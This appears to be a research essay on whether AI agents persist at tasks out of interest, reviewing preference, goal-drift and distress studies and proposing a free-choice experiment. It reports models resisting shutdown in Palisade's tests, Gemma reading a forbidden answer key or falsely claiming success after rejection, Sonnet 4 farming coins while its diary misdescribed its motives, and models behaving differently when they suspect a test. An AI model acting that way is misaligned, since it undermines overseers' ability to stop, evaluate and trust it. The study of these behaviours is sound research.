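In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set themselves projects. In four they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. Every run of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and every run of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. One o3 agent read about ant colonies, invented an algorithm based on repellent scent trails, wrote code for it and spent the last cycle looking for bugs. An observer could easily take this for the behavior of a researcher who designs an experiment on the beach out of excitement.

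The prompt gave the agents a reason to work. It described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose proactively what to explore. The agents also could not stop, because the software started each new cycle regardless of what they had done in the last one. Running for ten cycles is therefore not evidence of persistence, and only staying with one project could be. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and the models' design. But he set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, between 0 and 0.2, so three runs from the same prompt would tend to be similar anyway.

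To test its self-knowledge, one of the Gemini agents predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, and afterwards explained that consulting itself first was consistent with its nature. This is a single case, but the agent gave a fluent account of its motives right after mispredicting its own behaviour.

### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared stated preferences with choices more systematically. They asked each of three Claude models 300 times what it would like to talk about, then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters from users. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive chores and criticism of the model. After a tour, the agent could read letters, change rooms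 or wait in the hallway.

In some sessions the agent learned, after four letters, that entering the room with its favourite topics now cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost two. In others, entering the criticism room earned it 20 coins and entering the favourite room earned two. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table gives the average number of letters the agent read in the favourite room, then in the criticism room.

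| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without coin rewards, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly read about the topics they had named. Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly across topics, so its reports hardly predicted its choices. Opus 4's willingness to pay is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems, because every agent started with 200 free coins, had nothing to spend them on except entry, and could read all 20 letters after paying once. The coin rewards also continued until the session ended, so the experiment does not show whether rewards undermine a preference once they stop.

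A prompt can easily create persistence. Sonnet 3.7 usually stopped exploring after five or six minutes and announced that it had answered every letter. To fix this, Tagliabue and Dung told it in a trial version that the environment held 80 letters, but it treated the number as an order to read all 80. They dropped the wording, which would have made Sonnet 3.7 look much more interested in letters.

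Reports and behaviour differed most clearly when money was involved. In one session Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 coins by re-entering the criticism room without reading anything there, while writing in its diary of "something almost magnetic about confronting these voices". A researcher with only the diary would have concluded that the criticism fascinated it.

Nahum and colleagues let models pick one of two tasks but stopped them before the chosen task began, so persistence played no part in the match between ratings and choices. In a separate part of the study, the models completed tasks, and the length of their answers correlated .18 with the motivation they had reported beforehand and .30 with what they reported afterwards. Both correlations are lower than the .4 or so that psychologists found between free-choice time and reported interest, and they are harder to interpret because a long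 answer may only mean that the task needed one.

### Repeating a goal

In the best existing test, players choose between mastered, failed and untried tasks in a potion-brewing game. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people on this game. On each of 144 trials, the player picks one of six potions, guesses its recipe and immediately learns whether the guess was right. The player can keep brewing a potion they know, return to one they got wrong or try a new one. The human players got nothing extra for learning recipes, so their exploration was largely intrinsically motivated.

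People chose the same potion twice in a row 54 per cent of the time and got 64 per cent of the recipes right on a surprise test at the end. Most of the models explored less than people did. In a version with acrobatic moves instead of potions, GPT-5 found one move that worked and kept performing it. It repeated its previous goal 99 per cent of the time and succeeded on 95 per cent of trials, but scored 25 per cent on the test.

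Nicholls would have expected similar behavior from an ego-involved person, who may choose an easy task to be sure of success. But the feedback never ended in this game, so a system trained to collect positive feedback would behave the same way even with no self-image to protect.

GPT-5.4's behaviour is harder to explain with either account. It played on the same kind of web page as the human participants, repeated its goal on 84 per cent of trials on average, and succeeded on only 27 per cent. In at least half of its runs, it almost never succeeded. It tended to repeat the ingredients as well as the goal, whether or not they had worked, whereas a player determined to prove herself would at least have changed the ingredients after failing.

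In a second game, players fill fishing nets with one kind of animal and lose their progress if they switch to another. People stick with a net long after switching would earn more points. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was so reluctant to switch that the model of its choices set no finite limit on the reward it would give up to avoid switching. Each full net earned a point, though, so all of them were still working for a reward.

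Wasted effort can make an agent less likely to change strategy, even when the effort was not its own. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote a record of fruitless searches into an agent's context and then let it change strategy. Agents switched 63.5 percentage points less often than after a neutral record of about the same length. Qwen switched about eight points less often when the work was described as someone else's than when it was described as its own, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agents persisted to justify their own decisions. This is a small difference in one model, but it suggests that the record of the work matters more than whose work it was.

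### Goals that outlast an instruction

An agent that pursues an old goal after receiving a new one has almost no external reason to do so. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents one goal, had them pursue a different one for a while, and then tested for ten steps whether they went back to the original. All the agents drifted from the original goal, and they drifted further after spending longer on the temporary one.

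A person who kept up a temporary job out of interest would look much the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) makes interest a less likely explanation for agents. In a simulated stock-trading job, most recent models held to their assigned goal of maximizing profit, even under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued the drift without correcting it. They had never pursued the other goal themselves, so a liking for it acquired through practice cannot explain why they continued. A record of an agent doing something may be enough to make a model more likely to continue it.

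Neither study varied success and failure, but both imply that in a free-choice test, an agent should enter the free period with a fresh or carefully balanced record. Otherwise, it may persist because it is continuing the transcript.

### Rejection and distress

Research on failure has mostly measured how models write about it. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles, then rejected their answers up to seven times. Another model scored 4,000 responses from each model for frustration on a scale of 0 to 10. More than 70 per cent of the eight-turn conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or above, compared with under 1 per cent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

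Gemma apologized for its "absolutely abysmal performance" and said it was giving up. The wording resembles that of someone whose self-worth is at stake, but it depends heavily on training. Before assistant training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed similar amounts of distress. Assistant training then raised it in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues later trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, and the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Evidence from the model's internals suggested that this training had reduced more than the expression of frustration.

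Directly changing a model's internal activity can also produce distress language. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg amplified one direction in that activity and asked models to complete a prompt ending in "I feel:". At medium strength, many wrote that they were worthless or failures. Because the prompt asked for a feeling and the researchers induced the response by amplifying the direction, the result shows that the models can produce such language, but not that failing a task normally brings it out.

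In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then a chance to do something it should not. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit. It did so 49 per cent of the time after seven neutral replies and 65 per cent of the time after seven rejections.

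Almost all of the increase came from reading the answer key, which rose by 38 points. This resembles the behaviour of an agent that follows the verdict rather than the task, since the key supplies an acceptable answer without solving anything. The result does not fully test that idea, because the agent was still being told to find a better answer ("Still wrong. Think harder.") and reading the key was a way to comply. Jhaveri and colleagues also counted quitting as misbehaviour, but a study of persistence needs to count it separately because it is the main alternative to continuing.

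Their comparison of words and actions is more informative. The frustration that a judge saw in the model's text did not predict whether it would break a rule, but internal activity associated with frustration did. Each increase of one standard deviation in this activity was associated with about 31 per cent higher odds of breaking a rule. Psychologists check people's behaviour against their reported interest because they have no better access to feelings. For a model, internal activity may be a better measure than the written report. However, amplifying this activity did not make Gemma misbehave more, so it may accompany the tendency to misbehave without causing it.

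### Models told that they would be stopped

The sharpest disagreement about AI persistence concerns models that kept working when they were about to be shut down. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a simple task and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some interfered with the shutdown and kept working. Palisade reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* that clearer instructions to allow the shutdown made this rarer, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

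Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in Palisade's set-up to confusion over priorities, though many readers saw self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished once the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown came first.

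A model with an overriding survival motive should have resisted shutdown under the clearer prompt too, so Gemini's result counts against a strong survival motive but does not rule out a weak one. A critic in the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposed that a model may recognize that staying on would help it reach many goals, yet give that less weight than an explicit order. Another participant replied that a narrower motive was enough, since an agent has a reason to prevent interruptions to its task until the task is finished.

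Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, and its title also attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks. Models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Confusion about which instruction ranked higher does not easily explain this result, because the system prompt has more authority, so placing the instruction there should have increased compliance.

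In all of these trials, the task was still unfinished when the warning came, so the agent still had a reason to continue. The obvious comparison is an agent that has finished its task. If it wants to stay on, it should resist then too, whereas an agent that wants to complete its work should let the machine stop. People likewise often resume an interrupted puzzle without any thought of proving themselves.

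### A subject that suspects a test

Deci's students believed they were alone, but that belief is hard to create in an AI system because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in earlier AISI tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor.

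At that rate, a free-choice experiment would satisfy the privacy condition in only about one session in five. Researchers cannot fix this by discarding the sessions in which the model mentions a test. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, so it would still have been aware of a test in most of the remaining sessions.

There is some evidence that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one line to a coding task, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice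 calls it tentative, but the drop in the newer model is large.

Taking a shortcut ends a hard task early. If a model avoids shortcuts because it suspects it is being tested, it will work longer, and an observer could record the extra time as interest in the task. Suspicion might instead make the model stop sooner if it takes the test to be about knowing when to stop.

Disguising the experiment better solves only part of the problem. In pilot runs, Tagliabue and Dung found that Opus 4 often suggested the rooms were a test of its reasoning or ethics. It stopped doing so after they changed the critical letters, but this is weak evidence that it no longer suspected a test, since Opus 4.6 left most of its suspicions unstated. AISI also explains that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning, so a model that expects an observer during real work is often right.

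A researcher can instead measure how an agent's belief that it is being watched affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 did too little of this. Anthropic scored 43 per cent of its audit transcripts as showing test awareness that shaped a real choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, but gave little indication of how behaviour changed. Adding a line about measurement to half of the sessions in a persistence experiment, as peralice did, would show whether a stronger belief in being watched changes how long an agent works, but not what the agent would do without that belief.

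### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed below extends research on ego involvement in humans to AI agents. Other studies have already run parts of it, as the table shows.

| Study | Had the reason to continue ended? | Did feedback vary? | New or failed tasks? | Reports against behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | Partly; the prompt asked for exploration | No | Free choice, but nothing had failed | Not systematically |
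| Tagliabue and Dung | Partly; the agent answered every letter | No verdicts, though one room held criticism | No failed tasks | Yes |
| Nahum and colleagues | No | No | Two untried tasks | Yes |
| Molinaro and colleagues | No | Yes, according to performance | Yes | No |
| Soligo and colleagues | No | Rejections only, in varying number | No | No |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | No | Rejections or neutral replies | No | Yes, with internal readings too |

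The agent first works on eight word puzzles, two of them too hard to solve in the steps allowed, so every agent solves some puzzles and fails others. The software then randomly assigns the agents to three equal groups. It tells one group that their total for the set met an undisclosed standard, tells another that it did not, and gives the third no verdict. The standard has to be undisclosed because an agent that could check its own total against it might ignore the verdict.

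The agent then receives a message that the assessment is over and nothing further will count. The software deletes the original instruction and keeps only a short record of the puzzles and the verdict, in an order that varies between sessions. The agent may return to the two failed puzzles, start new ones, read something unrelated or end the session. Choosing to end the session must actually end it, unlike in Szeider's set-up. The researchers count the steps the agent takes on each kind of puzzle.

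| Explanation of persistence | After success | After failure | After no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the puzzles | Mostly new puzzles | Mostly new puzzles | Mostly new puzzles |
| Seeking a passing verdict | Stops early | Works long, mostly on failed puzzles | Some work on failed puzzles |
| Wanting to finish what it started | Failed puzzles | Failed puzzles | Failed puzzles |
| General diligence | Both kinds, until none are left | Both kinds, until none are left | Both kinds, until none are left |
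| Momentum from the record | More of whatever came last | More of whatever came last | More of whatever came last |

Only the verdict-seeking agent should change much from column to column. If F is the number of steps on failed puzzles and N the number on new ones, the quantity to watch is

(F after failure − F after success) − (N after failure − N after success)

Suppose a verdict-seeking agent takes 30 steps on failed puzzles (F) and six on new ones (N) after failure, but five and four after success. F is 25 steps higher after failure and N is two steps higher, so the score is 25 − 2, or 23. An agent that likes novelty might take eight steps on failed puzzles and 25 on new ones whatever the verdict, and one that likes to finish might take 30 and five. Both score zero, but the split between F and N distinguishes them. That split is the weaker part of the test, because an interested agent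 may also return to an unsolved puzzle, as curious people do. A verdict-seeking agent might also try new puzzles to improve its total, which would lower the score, so the researchers should also compare total steps after success and after failure.

Self-reports are easier to collect from AI agents than from people, whose answers after the free period could reflect what they had just done. Jhaveri and colleagues avoided this by copying the conversation and questioning the copy, so the answers could not affect the original. A researcher can also run the same model on dozens of kinds of puzzle and check whether it persists longest on those it rates most interesting. The word-maze study could not compare a subject with itself in this way.

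The failure half of the design has the most support so far. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend that safety tests include a prior history of success and failure. Their experiment compared rejections with neutral replies but had no condition in which the model was told it had succeeded. In the human experiments, praise made ego-involved people stop sooner, so an experiment without praise could not test the clearest prediction.

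Running hundreds of sessions costs little, which solves the problem of small samples in the human studies. But testing one model five hundred times is more like testing one person five hundred times than testing five hundred people. It can establish precisely how that model behaves, while a general claim about AI agents would need many models with different training, and the results on distress suggest that their behavior would differ.
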